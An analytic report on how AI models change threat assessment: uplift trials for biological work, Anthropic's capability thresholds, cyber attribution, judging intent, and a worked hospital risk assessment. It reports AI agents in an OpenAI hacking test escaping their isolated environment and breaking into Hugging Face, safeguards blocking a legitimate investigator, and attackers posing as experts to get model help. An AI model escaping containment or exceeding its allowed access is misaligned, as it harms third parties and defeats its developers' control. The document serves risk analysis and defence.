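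The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy research. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

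The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could plausibly explain the difference. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. If the gain were real and applied to each of three linked steps, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple, according to the chain calculation used for the hospital.

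The cell-growing result also counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half of the beginners managed it with neither a mentor nor a model, although the researchers had expected them to find it difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work can replace some of what a mentor teaches.

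During the study, participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped, while those who had them became less convinced of their value.

### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials mostly used models from mid-2025, so the models don't explain the difference. The small number of successes in the laboratory doesn't fully explain it either. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But a gain as large as in the written trial would have raised completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to about 23%, and the laboratory result is compatible with at most about 17% at 95% confidence.

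Part of the explanation is that a written test checks only the answer. In a laboratory, someone also has to carry out the procedure by hand, notice when it isn't working, and go on to the next step. A model that gives better advice improves only part of that process.

Beginners also find it hard to judge advice. They may not know which details to mention when they ask a question, whereas the experts who write the test questions word them precisely and include the details that matter. In the laboratory, people with access to models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies. Two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

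A high score on a written test is evidence that a model could help with planning and diagnosis. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether beginners can do the physical work, but its participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up equipment, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### People, time and models

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its own trials with trained biologists, because the threshold it was testing for concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. Its results look different again:

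| Trial | Participants | Time | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, written and programming tasks | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Mostly mid-2025 | Over 17% accuracy with models, about 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core sequence with models, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, creative biology plans | 20 people with biology PhDs | Up to 20 hours over three days | Claude Opus 4.6 | About twice the score with the model, but no plan that experts broadly judged likely to succeed |
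| Anthropic, written virology protocol | PhD-level experts | Three days | Claude Opus 4.6 | Significantly fewer critical errors with the model, but still 6.6 on average |

A reader could find a row to support calling models either useless or transformative. James Zhang, who designed the six-attribute profile of attackers, warns that people often apply such results without knowing where a study's assumptions stop holding. Readers can infer little about a student working alone from a doubled score among people with doctorates, or about a state laboratory from a failed attempt by students.

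The virology protocol trial gave groups different amounts of time, which makes the models hard to compare. Groups using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 critical errors. Groups using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and groups using the older Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Because average errors fell with each extra day, nobody can tell from these figures whether Opus 4.6 is less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the different time limits may explain some of the gap.

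A determined group could work for a year instead of eight weeks, but the extra time wouldn't necessarily increase uplift, because people without a model would improve during that year too.

The choice of model creates a more predictable error. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. By December 2026 the result applied to models more than a year old, and it may understate what a beginner could do with a current one. The researchers advise against treating it as a worst-case estimate. RAND's trial with novice hackers became outdated in the same way, and RAND's later work found that models had made attacks much more accessible.

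Biology may not follow the same course, because better answers don't remove the waiting or the manual work. Software that guides a person through each step, or laboratory equipment that a model can operate, might change that by serving as scaffolding for laboratory work. The participants in 2025 had neither.

### The difficulty of ruling a capability out

Developers have to decide whether a model is dangerous before anyone has misused it. Anthropic separates tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can establish it. If a model can't do something that making a weapon requires, the company can rule out the larger capability. A model that passes such a test might still be unable to help someone make a weapon.

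By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for its next threshold, which concerned substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs". Anthropic judged from its expert trials that the model did not cross that threshold, but said that clearly ruling this out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". One reason it gave was that restrictions on sensitive information limited its understanding of the attackers and the capabilities they would need.

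That month, David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom James Zhang quotes, similarly told Canada's parliament that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

Anthropic had also changed the warning threshold in the virology protocol trial. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would have been an important signal. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the figure to 1.8, saying this better represented the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. Opus 4.6 made too many errors to meet either threshold, so the change did not affect that decision, but it mattered for the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, part of an online digest of that model's system card, gives an average of 4.3 errors, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The stricter threshold may well be more realistic,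 but when a developer changes a threshold shortly before a model would reach it, outsiders need to see the reasons in detail.

Anthropic's later system cards use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop a new one. In 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with varying confidence:

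- In April, it judged that Mythos Preview did not reach CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, lists weaknesses such as needlessly complicated plans and difficulty telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.
- In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
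- In July, it judged that Opus 5 did not reach CB-2, after running automated tests but no human trials.
- In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The July decision relied partly on a small amount of evidence. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic considered it the weaker model partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, after getting stuck checking its own work. Those three runs are a reasonable tie-breaker between the two models. But the conclusion that Opus 5 is below CB-2 depends on Mythos 5 also being below it, which Anthropic had found hard to judge a month earlier.

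In its external review, MCNAIR pointed out that the September decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Those evaluations are slow and expensive, and Anthropic skips them for models it doesn't expect to advance the frontier. If automated tests no longer separate the models, that expectation deserves more scrutiny.

Anthropic treats its models as having CB-1 capability as a precaution, which does not establish that a beginner can make a weapon with them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that in May 2025 the company could not rule out an earlier version of this threshold for Claude Opus 4, and added stronger safeguards. That summer, participants in the Active Site laboratory who had Opus 4 completed the core sequence no more often than people without models. The precaution was still reasonable, because an average over 77 students can't exclude a large benefit to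 one unusually able person, and wrongly calling a model safe could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards.

### From the trials to a real actor

What a real actor can get from a model also depends on access, which can change while the model stays the same. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

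Developers also adjust those safeguards after release. In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because the model was stopping too much legitimate work, but it kept its restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). An estimate that assumes the use of a hosted model should therefore give the date of the safeguards as well as the model's name.

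The two novice trials provide little evidence about current safeguards. Active Site's participants used models with the safety filters turned off. In the written trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, but that was in 2025, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so analysts don't need to establish whether a group has access to one. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to James Zhang. On that measure, a group using the open model instead of the closed one would have been at very little disadvantage.

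There is much less evidence about chemical weapons. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical testing for Opus 4.6 or Opus 5. It relied on monitoring and on blocking the most dangerous requests. It gives priority to biology because a pandemic could do the most damage. Yet Aum failed with biological weapons and killed people with a chemical one. If Danzig is right that trained chemists can work from a recipe, know-how is a smaller obstacle for chemical weapons than for biological ones, and materials, equipment and secrecy matter more. A model could still help a group that has no chemist, but no trial comparable to Active Site's has measured how much.

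An analyst can apply these findings by asking what a particular group or person lacks. Suppose two actors have access to a current open-weight model. One is a rich group that has rented a building but has no scientists. The other is a trained biologist working alone, with daily access to a university laboratory. The model can give the rich group explanations and plans, but its members would still have to learn the physical work, and the 2025 trial suggests that most would not succeed within eight weeks. The biologist already has the practical skill and can recognise bad advice, so a model that helps with an unfamiliar specialty may remove the main remaining obstacle. The rich group would probably show greater uplift on a written test, but the biologist is the more urgent concern if there is evidence that both want to do harm.

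## Judging intent and identity when capability is cheap

The lone biologist and the rich group without scientists are a threat only if they want to do harm. Analysts used to treat capability as some evidence of intent, because people rarely spend years and a lot of money on a means of attack they never expect to use. They also treated advanced tools as evidence of who was behind an attack, since few organisations other than states could afford them. Both inferences depend on capability being hard to acquire, so AI weakens both by making it easier to acquire.

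### What an expensive capability shows about intent

Suppose a group spends two years and $2 million on software that can only damage the control systems of power stations. The group may never use the software, but it has paid for the option. International relations scholars call this a costly signal, meaning an action that an actor with different intentions would probably not pay for.

Now suppose someone gets similar software from an AI model in an afternoon. That person may be planning an attack, but may be a student, a professional tester or just curious. As an invented example, if 40% of groups that want to attack power stations build such software and only 0.1% of other groups do, finding the software multiplies the odds that a group has hostile intent by 400. If AI raises those figures to 80% and 20%, finding it multiplies the odds by only 4.

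The expensive software was also good evidence of intent because it had only one use. A coding agent has thousands of uses, and even attack frameworks such as CyberStrikeAI have lawful users. Network access is just as ambiguous. Lin points out that an intruder may be after money, gathering intelligence or preparing for a later attack, and that the intrusion alone is unlikely to show which. Some easily made tools are still informative. A script that lists one hospital's backup servers is evidence of an interest in that hospital, even if a model wrote it in a minute.

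Capability was a questionable guide to intent even when it was hard to acquire. In a chapter of *From the Mind to the Feet*, edited by Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna (2011), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s with how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In all three cases, political leaders judged intent mainly by what the other side did, such as Germany's invasion of Czechoslovakia or the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to military strength. British agencies claimed that German foreign policy would depend on when the army reached its peak, and American agencies claimed that the balance of forces would drive Soviet expansion.

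Yarhi-Milo found that the American estimates neither stated this assumption nor considered alternatives to it, though she did not set out to judge whether the agencies were right. Questioning the assumption might have helped analysts see that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted something different from earlier Soviet leaders.

The agencies had a practical reason to watch armies, since an army takes years to build but a leader's intent can change overnight. AI removes much of that advantage, because an actor can now acquire some capabilities almost as quickly as it can decide to use them. Vandepeer gives a precedent from Northern Ireland, where the Provisional IRA became able to make bombs and mortars immediately before an attack. The number of weapons it had stored then became a much poorer guide to both its capabilities and its intent.

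Small arms are another precedent. Vandepeer cites an estimate of 640 million worldwide, about two thirds of them outside armed forces. In 2008 ten men with hand-held weapons killed 174 people in Mumbai. Police who know only that someone owns a gun know almost nothing about whether that person is planning a massacre. The ability to carry out a simple cyberattack is becoming similarly weak evidence of intent.

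### Unknown flaws and the assumption of a state

The second inference is about the attacker's identity, and the best evidence for it was often a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Finding one and writing a reliable exploit for it could take a specialist months, and brokers paid over $1 million for the best exploits. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes a general assumption that highly sophisticated attacks involve states, but acknowledges exceptions. In 2023, for example, the criminal group Clop used a zero-day in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations.

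In May 2026 Google disclosed that criminals had apparently got a zero-day with an AI model's help. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal groups were planning together to attack many organisations at once. Their exploit, a script aimed at a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web, let someone with a valid username and password skip the second login step. Google worked with the tool's maker to deal with the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

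Google was highly confident that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script contained many explanatory comments, was laid out like a textbook example, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

Those traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but they don't show who found the flaw. Google's argument about that rests partly on the kind of flaw. The programmer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Traditional scanning programs look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such contradictions, whereas language models are good at spotting them. But an experienced person reading the code could also have spotted this one, then asked a model only for the script.

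Either way, an analyst who had only the exploit and still associated zero-days with states would have suspected the wrong kind of attacker. The flaw was fairly modest, since it was useless without a stolen password. A zero-day that takes over a fully updated phone without any action by its owner is still better evidence of a rich organisation, though the falling price of finding Chrome's flaw suggests this may not last.

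States are using models for the same work. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. A large collection of working exploits is therefore no longer good evidence of a large staff.

Without this inference, analysts find it harder to choose between explanations that fit the same technical evidence. Lin imagines an attack on the United States that investigators trace to computers in a country called Zendia. Zendia's leaders may have ordered it, junior officials may have acted without permission, patriotic citizens may have acted on their own, criminals may have acted on the government's behalf, or outsiders may have hijacked the computers. Analysts could once discount the patriotic citizens if the attack was advanced enough, but with capable models available to everyone, they need another reason to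 do so.

### What still identifies an attacker

Investigators have had to work with uninformative tools before. The hacker known as Phineas Fisher relied largely on public ones, which Buchanan writes in a paper for the Belfer Center makes attribution harder but not impossible. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* lists tools as only one of six kinds of evidence, along with the victim, the purpose of the targeting, the attacker's methods, infrastructure, and traces of identity.

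*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into a technical level (how the attack worked), an operational level (what kind of attack and attacker it was), and a strategic level (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty usually grows from the technical level to the strategic, because log files can show how an intruder got in but rarely show a motive. AI leaves much of the technical work intact but does the most damage at the operational level, where investigators infer an attacker's profile from its methods.

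**Infrastructure.** Attackers need servers, internet addresses and accounts, and investigators can link operations that share them. Models make it easier to avoid this overlap. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal whose agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and changed internet addresses without an operator's involvement. The Chinese-linked group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software, probably for managing a relay network, which hides the origin of traffic by passing it through several devices. Someone still has to rent or hijack those devices, and rentals leave payment records.

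Google's records exposed APT27's project, but such records are becoming harder to interpret. Another Chinese-linked group used a relay service that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which can hide who sent each request.

Clumsy English in a deceptive email used to suggest a foreign author. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an Iranian-linked group has used AI, including Gemini, to translate text and adapt messages to local readers. Fluent writing is therefore almost useless as a clue to where an attacker comes from. The language operators use when writing prompts is a better clue. One Kimsuky member, for example, wrote a question in Korean before translating it for ChatGPT.

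**Working patterns.** Investigators often compare an intruder's active hours with office hours and public holidays in different countries. Agents can work through the night and at weekends, so command times may show nothing about the operator's location. The times when a person gives the agent a new goal or approves a step are still informative, but a victim can rarely see them.

**Targeting.** The choice of victims is harder to disguise with a model, because the attacker wants something from them, but one victim is seldom enough to identify the attacker. In 2015 attackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. OODA Loop's *It's 2024 Time to Have Attribution Standards in Cyberspace* (2024) recounts that the French authorities first saw the attack as retaliation for France's fight against Islamic State, and that later evidence pointed to the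 Russian military. Years of interest in the same ministries and policy questions would be much harder to fake. But AI also makes it easier to attack irrelevant organisations as a distraction, so analysts should give most weight to the victims on whom an attacker spent the most effort.

**Human sources.** Informants, defectors, arrested members and intercepted conversations can show who gave an order and why. AI obscures this kind of evidence the least, though sources can lie and easily made voice clones make unverified recordings less trustworthy. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. An internet address may be enough to identify the machine, but other kinds of evidence seldom identify the responsible party, and doing so often takes someone who witnessed the decision.

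### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026 investigators faced a highly capable attack with no hostile person behind it. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that moved through several internal systems over a weekend, took credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, concluded that autonomous agents had run the whole operation, and reported the matter to the police.

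Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards turned off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test's tasks. OpenAI says nobody intended this.

An outside analyst could have inferred a good deal on 16 July. Hugging Face was right that agents had done the work, and noticed that their software seemed to derive from a tool for security research. It said it didn't know which model they used, but suggested only two possibilities: a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model without any. In fact, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol under test conditions.

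The usual reasoning about motive would have done worse. A patient, multi-stage intrusion into an important AI company looked like espionage. The weekend timing looked like an attempt to avoid the staff, though no person had chosen it. The absence of a ransom demand made ordinary crime less likely but was consistent with espionage. The security-research software suggested a tester, but by then criminals were using such software too.

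The most useful clue would probably have been what the agents were looking for. If the logs showed repeated searches for material from one hacking test, an analyst could reasonably have asked who was running that test. Without such a clue, the best available finding was something like this:

*Autonomous agents carried out the intrusion and were highly capable. The operator, the model and the purpose are unknown. Espionage, crime and an AI test that escaped its controls are all possible.*

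Analysts should now include the last possibility, which few would have included before July 2026. OpenAI provided the evidence that settled the question, having noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. If OpenAI had missed the activity or kept quiet, outsiders might have spent months looking for a spy.

The case also doesn't fit Singer's formula, in which zero intent means zero threat. OpenAI did not intend to harm Hugging Face, but the agents harmed it anyway. An assessment of who might attack an organisation therefore needs a separate entry for capable systems that could cause damage by accident. Better containment by the developer can reduce that risk, but deterrence can't, because the damage is unintended.

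### Finding the few who are willing

Most attacks are still carried out by people who want to do harm, and these people are harder to identify when more people have the capability to attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 people are able to carry out an attack and 1 in 100 of them is willing, which makes 20 potential attackers. If AI raises the number of able people to 200,000 and 1 in 1,000 of them is willing, there are 200 potential attackers, but they make up a smaller share of the people who are able.

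| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who are willing | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Threats | 20 | 200 |
| Able people checked for each threat found | 100 | 1,000 |

The danger has grown tenfold, but ability is now ten times less useful for identifying dangerous people. Investigators could once have listed everyone with the necessary skill and investigated each of them. Doing so would now require 200,000 investigations, all but 200 of them into harmless people.

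The fall in willingness is an assumption, though a plausible one. Some people used to spend years learning to attack because they meant to do it, while many of the newly able never made that decision. But skilled people also had well-paid legal work, which gave them less reason to turn to crime. If the newly able were as willing as the old experts, there would be 2,000 threats, and ability would be as good a filter as before.

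If willingness does fall, analysts should put less effort into finding out who can carry out common attacks and more into finding out who wants to. They can look for steps that only someone planning an attack would need to take, such as buying stolen passwords for a particular company, recruiting one of its employees or arranging a buyer for its data. Rid and Buchanan note that a financial motive is easier to identify than a political one, so this is easier for crime than for political attacks.

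A single sign is rarely enough to establish intent. If a sign is ten times as common among willing people as among the rest, it raises the probability that someone is willing from 0.1% to only about 1%. Three such signs raise it to about 50%, provided they are independent. Similarly, Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders changed their views of an adversary in response to several of its actions, even when one action later seemed decisive.

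Capability remains a useful filter where it is scarce. Few people have the hands-on skill to make a biological weapon, so an analyst can learn a lot from who has it.

One objection is that intent is harder to observe than capability. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said satellite photographs had shown that American guesses about enemy missiles were "way off", and that the country had been building weapons it didn't need. Satellite photographs can't correct guesses about motive in the same way. Lin quotes a former Justice Department official who described colleagues as "often wrong, but never in doubt" about the source and purpose of attacks.

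That is a good reason to state judgments of intent with less confidence and to write down what would change them. But it doesn't justify continuing to measure capability instead, because an accurate count of 200,000 capable people doesn't show which 200 to worry about.

The harm to innocent people is a stronger objection. Suppose an AI provider scans its users' conversations with a system that flags 90% of willing attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among the original 2,000 able people, it would flag 18 attackers and about 20 innocent users. Among the 200,000, it would flag 180 attackers and about 2,000 innocent users, so a flagged person would have only an 8% chance of being a threat. The provider would also have read the conversations of all the people it didn't flag.

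During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face had to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Asking users to explain themselves doesn't solve the problem, since Google Threat Intelligence Group caught one state-linked group posing as security experts to get help finding flaws in routers.

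A flag from broad scanning can justify a small step, such as a refusal or a request to verify an account, but not an accusation. More intrusive data collection should wait until several independent signs point to the same person. This rule will miss some attackers, especially those who work alone and tell nobody.

Some defences work without anyone finding those attackers first. Lin divides responses to a threat into keeping the adversary out and being able to carry on if that fails, and advises spending more on the second when the worst outcomes seem likely. A hospital that can restore its records within a day, and treat patients on paper until then, is better protected against all 200 willing attackers, identified or not.

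## Combining the parts into a rating and keeping it current

A hospital that can't afford every defence has to decide how much to worry about a particular group. By this stage the analyst has separate estimates of the operators' skill, the model's contribution, the group's intent and the strength of the hospital's defences. Combining them into a single score would be convenient, but the formula the analyst chooses can change which group looks most dangerous.

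### Adding and multiplying

Suppose an analyst gives two actors marks from 0 to 1 for intent, capability and the harm a successful attack would do. The marks are invented:

| | Intent | Capability | Harm | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 1.8 |
| Actor B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.5 |

Actor A badly wants to do serious harm but can hardly do anything. Adding the marks puts A first because its high marks make up for the low one. Multiplying them, as in Singer's formula, puts B first because A's low mark then counts heavily.

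Multiplying the marks is the right way to estimate expected harm, provided they are quantities that can sensibly be multiplied. If A has a 90% chance of trying, a 10% chance of succeeding when it tries, and would destroy 80% of a hospital's records if it succeeded, the expected loss is 7.2% of the records. For B it is 12.5%. Adding A's three marks gives 1.8, which is not an expected loss.

Addition is better for deciding whom to look at first, because A may need only one improvement to become dangerous. If a new model raises A's capability from 0.1 to 0.5, A's product rises to 0.36, nearly three times B's, while its sum rises only from 1.8 to 2.2. Someone using the sum would already have been watching A, but would hardly have noticed the increase in danger.

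Multiplication is also very sensitive to errors in a low mark. If A's capability is 0.2 rather than 0.1, the product doubles to 0.144 and A ranks above B, while the sum barely changes. AI makes capability harder to estimate, so an analyst who ranks actors by multiplying should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible marks.

### Anthropic's risk score

The risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts adds its components. Its full name is the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES:

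Risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat points cover the clarity of the user's intent, technical sophistication, signals from threat intelligence and attempts to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" here means how far the model could enable the harm the user asked for and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and the programming interface score highest for interface risk because they can automate actions. The impact points combine scores from automated classifiers with investigators' judgment of the actual or possible consequences.

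Guru and colleagues contrast this with the traditional formula, threat × vulnerability × impact. They wanted a score that would still direct defenders' attention when one part was absent or unclear. Multiplying would assign zero risk to a novice who makes a working exploit by accident, because the novice has no harmful intent, and to a malware author with no known victim, because the impact would be zero.

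The novice's case is a good reason to add the parts rather than multiply them. Even if the person is harmless, the model has produced a dangerous program and the company needs to know. The malware author's case is a weaker reason, because malware with no known victim may still have an impact. If the analyst enters a 10% chance that someone will use it, instead of a zero, multiplying won't reduce the rating to zero.

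ARiES would be a poor guide for a hospital. An account could collect 70 points without any impact, and an account with 60 points isn't twice as dangerous as one with 30. The formula leaves out the victim's defences, so it doesn't measure net capability. These faults matter much less to a provider that only needs to decide which accounts its investigators should read first.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the skill grade, its most doubtful part. When Guru and colleagues removed the grade, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order).

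### Directive 203

An analyst advising a hospital should usually keep the parts separate and give a probability for each. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has rules for writing such judgments. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of words:

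| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges share their end points, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". An analyst can avoid the problem by giving the number as well.

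Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, while likelihood describes the event. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone guessing about an unknown group might also say 50% with almost no confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers may confuse the two. A reader told "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" may conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst meant only that the evidence was thin.

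Under the directive, analysts should also put the main message first, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. They should name developments that would change their judgment and explain how that judgment differs from earlier ones. They should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

The next part applies these rules to the five extortionists. The hospital now has a name, Eastmere. All the evidence and probabilities are invented.

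### Assessment: the threat to Eastmere Hospital, 5 December 2026

There is almost no chance (about 4%) that the group will encrypt Eastmere's patient records before 30 June 2027. This is the first assessment of the group's threat to the hospital. It covers open-weight models released by 1 December 2026.

| | Judgment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator skill | No member can write a working exploit without a model | Likely (75%) |
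| AI-assisted capability | With its model, the group could encrypt the records of a hospital this size if nobody opposed it | Likely (70%) |
| Intent | The group will try to attack Eastmere before 30 June 2027 | Unlikely (30%) |
| Net capability | If it tries, it will encrypt Eastmere's records within 30 days | Very unlikely (12%) |

The evidence comes from a leaked chat between five members, scripts that connect a model to scanning software, and records of two earlier intrusions. The members run well-known attack kits competently but ask each other basic questions about hospital networks. Eastmere is on their list of nine possible victims. One member asked what a staff login there would cost, but nobody appears to have bought one.

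The assessment assumes that the group uses GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or something similar. It also assumes that Eastmere keeps updating its systems monthly and still has nobody watching them at night.

Confidence is moderate in the judgments about operator skill and AI-assisted capability. The chat covers several months of work, and published tests show what similar models can do, but nobody has tested this group's own software. Confidence is low in the judgment about intent, which depends on one chat in which members may have been boasting. It is also low in the judgment about net capability, because no test team has attacked a copy of Eastmere's network.

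Another possible explanation is that an experienced developer outside the chat wrote the scripts and would help with a difficult target. This is very unlikely (15%). The scripts are better than the members seem able to write, judging by their messages, but using an AI model to write them would explain that equally well. If the developer exists, the group's chance of success against Eastmere is about 25%.

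These developments would change the assessment:

- If the group bought a working Eastmere login, an attempt would become much more likely, and the chance of getting in on one try would rise from 20% to about 80%.
- If new messages showed an outside developer correcting the code, the rival explanation would become the main one.
- If Eastmere hired a night-time monitoring service, the group's chance of success might fall from 12% to about 4%.
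- If someone released an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the analyst would need to write a new assessment.

### Where the numbers come from

The earlier four-step table gave the group a 5% chance of success with an open-weight model and one attempt at entry. Five independent attempts would raise that to 18%. But repeated attempts against one hospital aren't independent, because a defence that stops the first will often stop the second. The analyst therefore chose 10%, then allowed for the outside developer:

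85% × 10% + 15% × 25% = about 12%

The main judgment combines this with the chance that the group tries at all:

30% × 12% = about 4%

Multiplying works here because each figure is a probability and the 12% is conditional on an attempt. Multiplying by the 70% for AI-assisted capability as well would count the model's abilities twice, since the 12% already includes them.

Eastmere's managers may read "almost no chance" and stop worrying, although 4% is a substantial risk for an event that could close a hospital. A national health agency would face about a 28% chance that at least one of the nine hospitals on the list lost its records, if each had the same risk (3.6% before rounding) and the risks were independent.

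A single outcome can't show whether an analyst was right to give an attack a 12% chance of success. If the analyst gives 50 different attacks that same chance, about six should succeed. If 20 do, the analyst has been underrating attackers.

A good warning can also prevent the event it describes. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) discusses the American preparations to attack Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962. The attack never came, but only because the Soviet Union expected it and agreed to remove the missiles, so the preparations did reveal something about American intentions. If Eastmere hires a monitoring service and the group then stays away, the analyst should record both facts before counting the forecast as right or wrong.

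### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessments

Britain's NCSC publishes real assessments in a similar form, covering the whole country instead of one hospital. They use a British scale on which "unlikely" means about 25–35% and "highly likely" about 80–90%. Its first assessment of AI, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. The second, published in May 2025, covered the period to 2027. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028.

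The NCSC launched its annual report in the same month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency considered it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That judgment specifies a harm, a type of target, a deadline and a probability, but "AI-powered malware" is ambiguous. It could mean malware that a model wrote or malware that queries a model while it runs. The first is already common, so the forecast is much bolder if the NCSC meant the second.

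The annual report also separates intent from capability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

Such judgments can go out of date. In May 2025, the NCSC wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027", and it expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. Nineteen months later, AISI reported that both Astra models had broken through its Zero Energy network without human help.

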